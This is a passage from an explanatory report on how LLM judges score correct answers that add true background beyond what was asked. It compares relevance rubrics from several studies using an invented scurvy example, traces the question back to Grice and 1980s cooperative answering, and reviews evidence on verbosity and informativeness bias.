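# How LLM judges score correct answers that say more than the question asked

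## What relevance scores measure, and what a knowledge-rich answer is

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's output. Developers turned to LLM judges because human graders are expensive and older automatic metrics are crude. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE only count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, and they do badly on open-ended questions, as Li, Jiang and colleagues point out in their survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024).

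A developer needs grades to tell whether one model beats another, or whether a recent change to a product made its answers worse. Some judges also label training data or pick documents for a model to read, as Li and colleagues describe. A quirk in how judges grade can therefore affect what models learn to write as well as how they rank.

In the survey's notation, a judge J grades answers C₁ to Cₙ and returns a result R, written R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). In pointwise judging (n = 1), the judge sees one answer and usually scores it. In pairwise judging (n = 2), it sees two and typically picks the better one. A judge can grade answers on a single attribute, and the survey lists six: relevance, helpfulness, safety, reliability, logic and overall quality.

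Relevance means how far an answer addresses the question asked, scored separately from whether the answer is true. That is simple enough when an answer misses the question altogether. It gets harder when an answer deals with the question and then keeps going. Suppose someone asks what causes scurvy. A terse answer, meaning a correct answer that gives only what the question requires, names a lack of vitamin C in the diet and stops. A knowledge-rich answer gives the same cause and adds true background, for instance that the body cannot make vitamin C and that treatment works within days. Many scoring methods treat whatever the question did not strictly require as irrelevant, so the second answer can come out with the lower relevance score although nothing in it is wrong. (Judges can also err the other way, through verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers when quality is equal.)

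"Knowledge-rich answer problem" is a convenient label for this, not an established name. An exact-phrase web search and two searches of a preprint archive on 6 December 2026 found no work that uses the phrase.

### Relevance and the scores next to it

Relevance has four close neighbours, and true background affects each of them differently.

| Score | What the grader checks | Effect of adding true background |
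|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How far the answer addresses the question | In dispute |
| Correctness | Whether the answer is right and its statements are true | None |
| Completeness | Whether everything needed is there | None, or a gain |
| Concision | Whether the answer avoids spare words and material | A loss, if the grader counts background as spare |
| Faithfulness | Whether the statements come from the supplied sources | A loss, if the background comes from the model's memory |

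In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) similarly separates three measures for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched for the question. Precision is whether everything in the response is correct, recall is whether the response contains everything expected, and relevance is whether everything in the response is related to the question. Relevance scores therefore depend on how a grader interprets "related to". The role of vitamin C in the body is related to the question of what causes scurvy but doesn't answer it, so a grader will pass it only if a relation to the question is enough.

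Correctness is the easiest of the five to judge separately from extra material. Under the guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), if the right answer is "December 20", then "December 20, in Paris" is also correct, provided the part about Paris is not wrong. An answer that opens by thanking the user for the question is correct too, but "December" alone is incorrect. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), which deals with edited facts in language models, has a looser rule for its LLM judge, which must assess the requested fact and disregard any additional claims that do not establish it. Under both rules, a right answer with true additions is still correct, but a false addition makes it incorrect under the first rule and might not under the second.

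Relevance is less clearly defined, because people who write judge prompts often include other criteria in it. In *The RAT* (2026), an LLM judge of RAG answers must reply "Yes" or "No" on whether an answer is relevant. The judge considers whether the answer covers all aspects of the question and whether it provides only correct information from the documents. The relevance verdict therefore also covers completeness, correctness and faithfulness. Under a literal reading of the prompt, one true sentence that the model supplied from memory is enough for a "No", though judges may well apply the prompt less strictly.

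The overlap with concision is at least as bad. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM judges favour their own output. Trained annotators and nine LLM judges rated 5,364 answers on six dimensions. One was conciseness, defined as focus on the input without irrelevant content, and the judge prompt for it is about how relevant and focused the response is. The sample question is who was president of the US in 1954. The concise answer is "Dwight Eisenhower was president of the US in 1954", and the poor one is "Adlai Stevenson lost the presidential race in 1954". The poor answer is false, since 1954 had no presidential race, but it is also one word shorter than the concise one, so this dimension doesn't mainly measure length.

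The annotators' conciseness ratings are also hard to interpret. All three annotators agreed on conciseness for 88% of answers and on completeness for 67%. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was only 0.15 for conciseness and 0.47 for completeness. Probably nearly every answer got a high mark for conciseness, which made raw agreement likely even by chance, and the annotators agreed much less about which answers were the exceptions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues warn that alpha is unreliable on such lopsided ratings, so the low figure is weak evidence that the annotators were confused, but it gives little reassurance that they weren't.

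A study can define factuality and relevance separately and still merge them in the final grade. Brabant did this for the human scoring in the same study, using one scale from 1 to 5. A factual, relevant response with the right amount of detail gets a 5. A factual response gets a 4 if it lacks useful information or contains too much that is unimportant, so the score alone does not show whether the answer said too little or too much. Two evaluators used the scale quite consistently on 96 questions (their scores correlated at 0.85), but both worked at the same company, and they had to decide for themselves what was unimportant.

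Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that compares answers in pairs, gives more credit for background information. Its judge prompt, which *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reprints, lists helpful, relevant and concise as separate considerations. The judge must then look for missing information that would be "beneficial to include", which is a broader standard than what the question required. A knowledge-rich answer could do better on that standard and worse on concision, but the single verdict on which answer is better would not show this trade-off.

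### Four kinds of extra material

Much of the confusion comes from treating everything beyond the bare answer as one thing, so it helps to break an answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. A direct claim answers the question. The rest can be useful claims, true but off-topic claims, false claims or padding.

A useful claim is true and helps the reader understand or use the answer, though nobody asked for it. For most people who ask what causes scurvy, it is useful to know that vitamin C clears it up quickly. An off-topic claim does not help with the question even when it is true, such as the origin of citrus trees when the user has bleeding gums. An answer that makes a false claim, such as that scurvy is contagious, should lose its correctness score, whatever the claim does to relevance. Padding is words that add no information, such as complimenting the user or repeating the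 cause, and should be penalised under concision.

Extra claims make an answer knowledge-rich only if they are useful. People dispute a low relevance score only when the extra claims are useful, since few would defend including a useless one, such as the claim about citrus trees.

Some published scales produce scores that can't distinguish padding from useful detail. The verbosity scale in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) runs from 0 for succinct to 4 for verbose, and a response can be verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". This is a reasonable way to measure length, but using the score as a penalty would penalize useful claims as well as padding.

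*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) has a more helpful scale, with gradations that a choice between relevant and irrelevant lacks. A judge rates pieces of background knowledge for a question and its answer from 1 (unrelated) through 3 (generally helpful) to 5 (essential). On this scale, the role of vitamin C in the body would probably score 3 or 4, and the citrus trees 1 or 2. The scale was designed to check the knowledge behind a model's reasoning, so this report is borrowing it for a different purpose. Using it still takes judgement, because whether a claim is useful depends on who is asking and why, and even experts disagree about it.

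### The scurvy example

An invented example makes the scoring methods easier to compare. The question is "What causes scurvy?" Answer A is terse and has two claims. Answer B has the same two claims and six more. There are also two possible reference answers, which are model answers, usually written in advance, that the judge compares with the answer it is grading.

| Claim | Kind | Answer A | Answer B | Short reference | Fuller reference |
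|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C | Direct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lack comes from the diet | Direct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The body cannot make vitamin C | Useful | – | Yes | – | – |
| The body needs vitamin C to make collagen | Useful | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Typical symptoms are tiredness, bleeding gums and easy bruising | Useful | – | Yes | – | – |
| Scurvy usually takes months to appear | Useful | – | Yes | – | – |
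| Vitamin C treats it, and most people feel better within days | Useful | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Citrus trees come originally from Asia | Off-topic | – | Yes | – | – |

The *Scurvy* page from the NHS, Britain's health service, last reviewed in 2023, supports the medical claims about the cause, the link to diet, the symptoms and the quick recovery. Healthdirect, an Australian health information service, supports the rest: people can get vitamin C only from food or supplements, the body of someone with scurvy cannot make enough collagen, and the disease can develop after at least two to three months without enough vitamin C.

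Answer B therefore has eight claims, of which two are direct, five useful and one off-topic. The count is partly a convention, since splitting the three symptoms into separate claims would give ten and change any proportion calculated from the claims. Both references are sound. A writer who took the question literally would produce the short one, while a writer of patient leaflets would produce something closer to the fuller one.

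### Older arguments about saying too much

Philosophers and engineers were arguing about answers like B long before anyone used a language model as a judge. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described talk as normally a cooperative effort and listed maxims that speakers expect one another to follow. The two maxims of quantity are to be as informative as the exchange requires and to be no more informative than that. The one maxim of relation is "Be relevant". Grice illustrated quantity with two people mending a car. If one needs four screws, the other should hand over four, not two or six.

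But Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, which he called "disputable". He suggested that an over-informative speaker may merely waste time without breaking any rule of cooperation. He also saw that extra information can raise side issues and lead hearers to look for a special point that isn't there. But he thought a separate rule might be redundant, because the maxim of relevance would have the same effect. Scoring methods that count surplus information as irrelevant also treat saying too much as a failure of relevance, but without Grice's reservations. Grice put brevity under a separate heading, manner, and thought long-windedness a milder fault than saying something one believes false. How the maxims overlap is still an open question. *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* (Schwellenbach, 2025) proposes a revision to settle controversies that earlier attempts to merge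 the maxims left unresolved.

Builders of question-answering systems took up these ideas in the 1980s. Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker (1992), in *An Overview of Cooperative Answering*, treat the maxims as a test of whether an answer is cooperative. Researchers in the field worried mostly about systems that said too little. In *Case Role Filling as a Side Effect of Visual Search* (1983), Marburger and Wahlster used "over-answer" to mean volunteering information that nobody had specifically requested, and they wanted their system to do it. In their everyday example, the question is "Are you going to travel this summer?", and "Yes, to Sicily" is a better reply than "Yes" alone. It is also better than "Yes, by plane" when the answerer has no special knowledge of the asker.

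The engineers therefore needed a rule for choosing which details to add. Their system, HAM-ANS, answered questions about traffic at a street intersection for a user who could not see it. Marburger and Wahlster had it add the details it had to establish anyway to check that an event took place. To confirm that a bus had stopped, for example, HAM-ANS had to determine where the movement ended, so it reported the street. It left out that the driver stepped on the brake, because it could confirm the stop without determining the cause. A companion paper, *Over-Answering Yes-No Questions* (Wahlster, Marburger and colleagues, 1983), describes choosing additions by anticipating obvious follow-up questions and weighing informativeness against simplicity. By that standard, the treatment claim in Answer B clearly belongs, since "how do I get rid of it?" is about the most obvious follow-up.

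Webber (1986), in *Questions, Answers and Responses*, argued for a clear distinction between an answer to a question and a response. Cheikes and Webber (1989), in *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation*, wrote that a response may combine a direct answer, information pertinent to that answer, and information pertinent to the asker's goals. They argued that a system should rate its options and choose among them, and that it may have to drop some simply to keep the reply short.

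In one of Cheikes and Webber's examples, a computer user at Berkeley asked how to send mail to another machine. The consultant gave the address, suggested writing to a certain colleague if problems continued, and added that this colleague was the machine's system manager. The question didn't call for that last fact, but Cheikes and Webber explain that once the consultant had mentioned the colleague, the user needed to know who that was. The collagen claim in Answer B works in the same way. It looks remote from the question by itself, but it explains the symptoms that the answer also lists, because a shortage of collagen is why people with scurvy bleed easily. A judge that compares each claim only with the question cannot credit that link.

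## Rating scales: how the wording of a relevance rubric lowers the score

Many LLM judges rate the whole answer in a single pass rather than claim by claim. This is the simplest form of pointwise judging. The judge reads the question, the answer, a definition of relevance and a rubric that describes each score level, then returns the number of the level that fits best. The default template in Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* requires the judge to read the user's input first, assess the response against the criteria, explain its rating step by step, and choose only from the ratings in the rubric. The judge in Microsoft's *RelevanceEvaluator.cs*, a source file from the company's .NET tools, receives a definition, the query and the response.

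A human reader could remark that an answer is correct but a bit long, whereas a judge must pick one of the rubric's levels. If the only level that mentions extra material is one below the top, a judge that follows the rubric will take a point off a correct answer that says more than the question asked, even if the judge has no bias towards short answers.

Scales like this use one number to rate both whether a response answers the question and whether it contains anything else. A terse answer does well on both counts, while a knowledge-rich answer does well on the first and arguably badly on the second. The judge has no way to score the two separately.

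### The scale from the LiveRAG contest

Some clear examples come from LiveRAG 2025, a contest in which every team's RAG system had to write its final answers with the same small model, Falcon3-10B. An LLM judge scored the entries, and people then checked the best ones. The organisers' relevance measure concerned the portion of a response that directly addresses the question, but they did not publish their exact judge prompts, so teams wrote approximations to use during development. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (Ran, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge prompt used to develop the winning system, and *RAGtifier* (Cofala, Xion and colleagues, 2025) gives the one used for another high-placed entry.

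| Score | Ran and colleagues ("relevance") | Cofala and colleagues ("correctness") |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct answer, no irrelevant content | Correct and relevant, no irrelevant information |
| 1 | Useful answer that may contain harmless irrelevant content | Correct, but contains irrelevant information |
| 0 | No answer, such as "I don't know" | No answer |
| −1 | Does not answer the question at all | Incorrect |

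Both scales put a correct answer with irrelevant material one point below a clean one. That point is half of what a system loses by not answering at all, and a third of what it loses by being wrong. The amount of irrelevant material makes no difference, so one stray sentence costs as much as five stray paragraphs. Ran and colleagues' wording for a score of 1 is especially odd, because it covers irrelevant content that does not harm the usefulness of the answer, and the answer loses the point anyway. (Their prompt does end by directing the judge to whether the response correctly answers the question, which might make some judges more forgiving.)

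Cofala and colleagues' prompt describes the scale as continuous, which would allow a 1.8 for an answer with one irrelevant claim among many relevant ones. But the judge must reply with an integer, so it has to round.

Averaging these scores hides the reason for a low one. Ran and colleagues tried 96 configurations of their system and chose the one with the highest average relevance, 1.75. A system could average 1.75 by answering every question correctly but adding something irrelevant to a quarter of the answers, or by answering eleven questions in twelve perfectly and getting the twelfth wrong. Most users would strongly prefer one of these systems to the other, but their averages are the same.

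Results from Cofala and colleagues suggest that the line between scores of 1 and 2 can matter a lot in practice. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, grade five ways of generating answers. On 250 multi-hop questions, which require information from more than one document, the judge's scores broke down as follows.

| Method | Scored 2 | Scored 1 | Scored 1 or 2 | Only partly supported by the documents |
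|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG | 92.9% | 5.6% | 98.5% | 5.1% |
| IterDRAG | 93.6% | 3.8% | 97.4% | 3.8% |
| Simple prompt | 91.2% | 6.0% | 97.2% | 5.2% |
| TrustRAG | 83.3% | 14.7% | 98.0% | 17.3% |
| Astute RAG | 62.0% | 35.5% | 97.5% | 36.6% |

The judge rated nearly all the answers from every method as correct, but the share that earned a 2 varied widely between methods. Astute RAG draws out what the model already knows and combines it with the retrieved documents, so a plausible reason for its low share of 2s is that its answers included true background from memory. Incomplete answers may also have lowered the share, because the score covers completeness and the scale has no level for a correct but incomplete answer. The judge may well have given those answers a 1 too.

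The last column closely tracks the share of 1s. Background from the model's memory would explain this, since it could lose points both for irrelevance and for lack of support. But the judge gave both scores in the same reply, so one may have influenced the other. Ran and colleagues used separate prompts and calls for the two scores to prevent this.

### A point off for tangents

Finer scales often have the same structure. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) uses a 1 to 5 relevance scale on which a 5 "directly and precisely addresses the question asked" and a 4 is mostly relevant with "minor tangential content". An answer that gets a 3 misses the core of the question, and one that gets a 1 is completely unrelated. The step from 5 to 4 therefore measures extra content, while the lower steps mostly measure failure to answer. An answer that gets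 the core right and then adds a page of tangential material fits neither a 4, because the tangent is not minor, nor a 3, because the answer does not miss the core.

The same rubric scores completeness separately, which helps. But when a question comes with a passage, the judge also rates grounding, or how well the passage supports the answer, and an answer that mixes the passage with outside knowledge gets a 3. A correct answer that adds outside knowledge could therefore lose one point for relevance and two for grounding.

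*Judging the Judges* describes a four-point scale from information retrieval, the study of search engines, for rating whether a passage answers a query. A passage scores 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, 2 if it has some answer but the answer may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information", 1 if it is related but doesn't answer the query, and 0 if it has nothing to do with the query. Lowering the score for a hidden answer makes sense for search results, since the reader may have to dig it out of a long page. It makes less sense when a model gives the answer in its first sentence and then adds background, because the answer isn't hidden.

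UMBRELA, a popular judge prompt for this scale, has stricter wording, which is reprinted in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025). The judge must give a 2 to a passage that has something very important but "also has some extra information", and a 3 to one that "only and entirely refers to the topic". Under this wording, any extra information can lower the score by a point, even if it doesn't hide the answer. However, the topic is broader than the query. If the query asks what causes scurvy, a passage that adds that vitamin C cures it is still about scurvy, so a judge could defend a 3. The judge returns only the number, so a developer can't tell which reading it used.

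Human assessors often use the second-best level. In the test data for *Judging the Judges*, they placed 808 passages at level 2 and 377 at level 3. About two-thirds of the passages with some kind of answer were therefore rated below the top level, though the labels do not show how many were unclear and how many just contained other material.

The conciseness scale that Spiliopoulou and colleagues gave to their annotators and LLM judges is based on the proportion of the output that is relevant to the input. At the top level all of it is relevant, and at the middle level roughly half is. One level above the bottom, an overwhelming amount is irrelevant or the relevant part is not a direct answer. This scale is fairer to an answer with one stray claim than a scale that only records whether the answer contains anything irrelevant. But it makes the score very sensitive to what counts as relevant.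 A judge that accepts only direct claims would call most of Answer B irrelevant, while one that also accepts useful claims would object only to the part about citrus trees.

### Wordings that leave room for more

Other rubrics don't specify whether extra material should lower the score. The *Response Relevance Evaluator* in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has five levels from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". Its documentation recommends it for detecting "off-topic or tangential responses", but the judge has to decide whether one tangent makes a whole response tangential.

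Microsoft's documentation for its RAG evaluators treats accuracy and completeness as part of relevance, much as the prompt in *The RAT* does, so it is hard to predict whether true background information will raise or lower the score.

A few rubrics explicitly permit additions. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (2026) scores the accuracy of model answers to questions about eye conditions as 1 or 0. An answer gets a 1 if it does not contradict the reference answer and contains nothing clinically incorrect, even if it adds information or leaves out details. Two LLM judges scored each answer, and a third broke ties. The score measures accuracy, not relevance, but a relevance rubric could easily include the same allowance for additional information.

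A rubric could go further and reserve its top level for answers that add useful detail, which would put Answer B above Answer A. That seems like an overcorrection as a default. Judges would mark down a good answer to someone who wanted only the cause of scurvy, and developers who trained models on such scores would probably get longer answers whether or not users wanted them.

### Where the scurvy answers land

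The table below places Answer B on each scale with and without its off-topic claim about citrus trees, to isolate the effect of useful background. A generous judge counts useful claims as relevant, while a strict judge counts only direct claims. The placements are based on the wording of each scale, not on scores from an actual judge.

| Scale | Answer A | B without citrus, generous | B without citrus, strict | Full B, generous | Full B, strict |
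|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveRAG teams' scales (−1 to 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance, Mehrabi and colleagues (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| UMBRELA passage prompt (0 to 3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conciseness, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 4 | 2 or 3 |
| Completeness, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (1 to 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy, *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (0 or 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

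A generous judge would not lower the score for useful background on any of these scales. Whether a judge does so depends on how it reads words such as "irrelevant", "tangential" and "extra". Cofala and colleagues' prompt favours a strict reading, because it defines relevance as the portion of the response that directly addresses the question. Ran and colleagues' prompt does not define "irrelevant content", so different judges could reasonably read it differently.

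The citrus claim alone also lowers B's score to 1 on the LiveRAG scales, even with a generous judge. A developer who saw that score could easily blame the five useful claims and train the model to drop them, when only the citrus sentence needed to be deleted.

### Repairs and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested several changes to rubrics and prompts, but mostly to address other errors. None of the experiments below compared the same answers with and without added true background, so any benefit for answers that include it is an inference. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow a rubric differently.

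The most obvious fix is to score relevance and concision separately. Answer B can then get full marks for addressing the question and lose points only for length or stray material, and a developer can decide how much that matters. The people who judged the LiveRAG finalists did something similar, scoring coverage, relatedness and quality separately from 0 to 2. Ran and colleagues' system got 1.61 for coverage, 1.88 for relatedness and 1.67 for quality. By these scores, its answers stayed on the subject and more often fell short on coverage, which a combined score would have hidden.

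Splitting a rubric into separate scales keeps extra material from lowering the relevance score only if the relevance scale omits the clause about extra material. Mehrabi and colleagues score completeness separately, but their relevance scale still deducts a point for a minor tangent. Microsoft's *RelevanceTruthAndCompletenessEvaluator.Prompts.cs* has the judge return separate scores for relevance and truth. This keeps a false statement from affecting the relevance score but does not settle how to score a true addition.

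A separate conciseness score may also be less reliable than the others. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that LLM judges tracked human ratings better on dimensions where the humans agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness. Human agreement on conciseness was low, so a developer should probably give that score less weight.

An easier option is to merge the top two levels after the judge has scored. Farzi and Dietz did this for one of their measures, counting passages at levels 2 and 3 as relevant and those at 0 and 1 as not relevant. This removes the penalty for extra information, which operates only between 2 and 3. On search data from 2023, the chance-corrected agreement between GPT-4o and human assessors was 0.31 on the full scale and 0.42 after the merge. DeepSeek V3 and three smaller models also agreed with humans more after the merge. But the merge also removes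 every dispute between 0 and 1, so the gain doesn't show that extra information caused the disagreements. The drawback of merging is that a crisp answer and a rambling one get the same score.

In *Prompting a Weighting Mechanism into LLM-as-a-Judge in Two-Step*, Xie, Gwizdz and Feng (2025) have the judge sort facts by importance. Critical facts directly address the query, supporting facts add context but aren't strictly necessary, and trivial facts are optional details. Critical facts correspond roughly to direct claims, and supporting facts to useful ones. The judge compares the response with a reference answer, checks for critical and supporting facts, and does not penalize missing trivial ones. It must also allow relevant facts that the reference lacks, which knowledge-rich answers need.

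The test used 192 questions about the documentation of Databricks, a data software company. A customised GPT-4o judge graded the answers first and matched the human verdict on 85.9% of them. Five other models then graded the same answers with the new prompt and matched the human verdict on 88.5% to 95.8%, which is 5 to 19 more answers.

This is encouraging, but Xie and colleagues wrote the prompt to address a different error, in which judges reject an answer for a minor omission, such as a software release date. They did not test the allowance for additional facts on its own, and the judge reports how many facts an answer missed but not how many it added. The comparison also changes both the model and the prompt, so better judges may account for some of the gain. The allowance covers only "relevant" additional facts, so a strict judge could still reject the collagen claim.

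Developers can also put worked examples or detailed guidelines in the prompt. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test of a GPT-4o judge on 94 sets of medical questions, reference answers and system answers. The judge scored six criteria, with separate scores for relevance and succinctness. On a scale from 0 to 3, its mean absolute error against a human reviewer was 1.20 with the initial prompt, 0.94 with expert-scored examples and 0.62 with guidelines.

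Halving the error is a large improvement, but the figures are averages over all six criteria, so the gain might have come mostly from medical accuracy or completeness. Absolute error also ignores direction, so it can't show whether the judge had been too harsh or too lenient on answers with extra material. Because the comparison used a single reviewer, the judge may partly have learned that person's preferences.

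Examples can also make a judge worse. Genovese and colleagues report that when Croxford and colleagues tested judges on summaries of patient records, adding a few examples worsened the performance of GPT-4o and some other models. For relevance, the choice of examples probably matters more than the number. If every top-scoring example is one sentence long, a judge could easily treat background as a fault. Adding an answer like B without the citrus claim to the top-scoring examples would be an easy way to counter this, but its effect is untested.

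Changing the judge prompt can reverse a trend. Cofala and colleagues tried three judge prompts on answers to 100 questions, while varying how many documents the system retrieved. When the judge only had to decide whether the generated answer or the reference was better, scores fell as the number of documents rose. When the judge used their version of the LiveRAG scale, correctness scores rose. The prompts differed in several ways, including the information given to the judge, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal.

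A prompt change that works for one judge may fail for another. Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine prompting strategies, including worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and an expert persona, on four open models in 27 languages. For question answering, the choice of strategy by itself explained about 6% of the variation in scores, the choice of judge explained 25%, and the interaction between the two (how much a strategy's effect depended on the judge) explained another 25%.

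The prompt had a large effect on Gemma 3 27B's scores. With a plain prompt, it gave the question-answering items an average of 2.29 out of 5, even though they were human-written reference answers. Other prompting strategies brought its scores into line with those of the other judges. Across all tasks, translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma's average by 0.83 but lowered another model's, Aya Expanse, by 0.32.

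Most of the items were reference answers, so the study provides little evidence about how judges treat surplus material. It also had no human ratings for question answering, so a higher score there is not necessarily more accurate. The persona prompt had the best overall correlation with human ratings, but this was measured only on translations and summaries. Even so, the interaction is large enough to be a good reason not to copy a rubric from someone else's paper and assume that it will produce fair scores for answers with background. A developer can check this with little effort by running pairs like A and B without the citrus claim through the judge they use.

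## How judges react when true material or padding is added

LLM judges are best known for verbosity bias, the tendency to favour longer answers. If they always favoured length, a knowledge-rich answer would score higher for being longer, and deductions for tangents would matter less. The evidence for this bias is real but patchy, and very little of it comes from tests that add useful, true claims to a correct answer.

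Recent studies of length alone have had different results. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that a judge decided, although winner and loser differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. When the summaries had to fit a fixed length budget, the slightly longer one won about 57%. Some of the wins in the first comparison may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

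Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that length had almost no effect on verdicts. They tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or less. However, they used only one pairwise rubric, and a correlation near zero could result from opposite reactions that cancel out, such as rewarding useful detail and penalising padding.

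### Padding and truncation

A cleaner test is to change an answer's length while keeping its facts the same, as Soumik (2026) did in *Judging the Judges*. For each of 50 questions on maths, coding, creative writing, facts and instruction following, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The expansions were supposed to elaborate without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie.

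Expansion bias is the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. If there are no ties, a score of +0.44 means the judge chose the longer answer 72% of the time and the shorter one 28%.

Another 25 pairs tested the reverse. Each had a thorough answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy cut off at the end of a sentence, about 40% of the way through. The judge was supposed to prefer the complete version.

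| Judge | Expansion bias, plain prompt | Expansion bias, step-by-step prompt | Expansion bias, steps and rubric | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

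Llama and the two Gemini models preferred longer text even when it was meant to add nothing. Their truncation scores don't show that they recognise quality, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every truncation pair right. The truncation test is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude. With the plain prompt, they did not reward filler but nearly always chose the complete answer, so they don't generally prefer short answers.

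Claude's −0.12 is a margin of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The score turned positive when Soumik asked for step-by-step analysis, and rose further when the prompt added a rubric. The rubric covered accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, and at least two of those give a judge a reason to reward elaboration. Someone choosing a judge therefore can't assume that Claude prefers concise answers under every prompt.

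In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" version was shorter than the base. Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length, so the results are a reasonable measure of preference for length but a less clear measure of how judges react to added filler. Every judge except GPT-4o also strongly preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content (+0.40 to +0.76), so any extra headings or lists in the longer versions could explain some of their wins.

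All five judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so the choice of judges is unlikely to explain why the two studies disagree. They may disagree because length acts as a tie-breaker. Answers in MT-Bench often differ in substance, whereas Soumik's pairs were meant to contain the same facts, so a judge had little besides length to tell them apart. Summaries of the same article are also very similar, which would fit the 74% that Zarei and colleagues found.

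Neither kind of pair tests the effect of adding true information that the question didn't require. The filler was not supposed to add any claims, and the truncated answers lost material that a complete answer needed. Other padding tests have the same gap. For example, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses a prompt that requires sentences "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant" and forbids new information.

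### When the extra text carries information

Longer answers usually say more, so some of what looks like a preference for length may be a preference for information. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that split an answer's win rate into desirability, which does not depend on length, and information mass, which does. According to the analysis, longer answers win mainly because of their information mass.

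Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. They define an answer's informativeness as how much it offers beyond the bare minimum, such as background, examples or reasons. Knowledge-rich answers are defined similarly, except that their additions must be true.

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then checked how often each judge agreed with human annotators. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. Zou and colleagues call this gap of 59.0 percentage points informativeness bias. The gap was still 44.6 points when the answers were nearly equal in length, so length explains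 less than half of it.

In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in an image. One correctly said that the image does not show the name, while the other invented a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, even though the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

These results are fairly strong evidence that judges can overvalue information. But the test focuses on cases where the more informative answer is worse, usually because it is wrong, so it does not show how judges compare two correct answers when one gives more background. It also records an overall preference rather than a relevance score.

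Some models instead favour correct answers less when they are longer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which developers train to score answers and then use in training other models. A language model rewrote correct solutions to school maths problems at two to three times the length, adding explanation and context. Four of the reward models then picked the correct solution over an incorrect one less often, with the largest fall from 81.2% to 56.2%. The fifth, DeBERTa, rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. The rewrites mixed explanation, context and wordiness, so it is unclear which of these caused the four models' falls.

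### Pairs in which the shorter answer should win

ContextualJudgeBench, introduced in *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the problem of true additions. Its 2,000 answer pairs test how well judges evaluate answers based on supplied documents. The judge must prefer the answer that is more faithful to the documents. If both are equally faithful, it must prefer the more complete one, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one.

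The conciseness part has 255 question-answering pairs and 244 pairs of summaries. In some of the question-answering pairs, a language model added direct quotations from the source documents to a good answer without changing its substance. In the others, one answer contains material that human annotators marked as irrelevant or redundant, and the other does not. The shorter answers average 116 tokens (word pieces) and the longer ones 281. The added quotations are faithful to the sources and usually on topic, so many are probably useful claims. Xu and colleagues still count the shorter answer as the right choice in every pair.

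A judge gets credit only if it picks the shorter answer in both presentation orders, so random choice would score 25%. On the question-answering pairs, 15 of the 20 judges scored below that, including all nine general-purpose models. Xu and colleagues then reran the test, this time instructing the judges to prioritize conciseness and telling them that responses should contain no more and no less than the instruction asks for.

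| Judge | Full list of criteria | Conciseness only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 46.7% |
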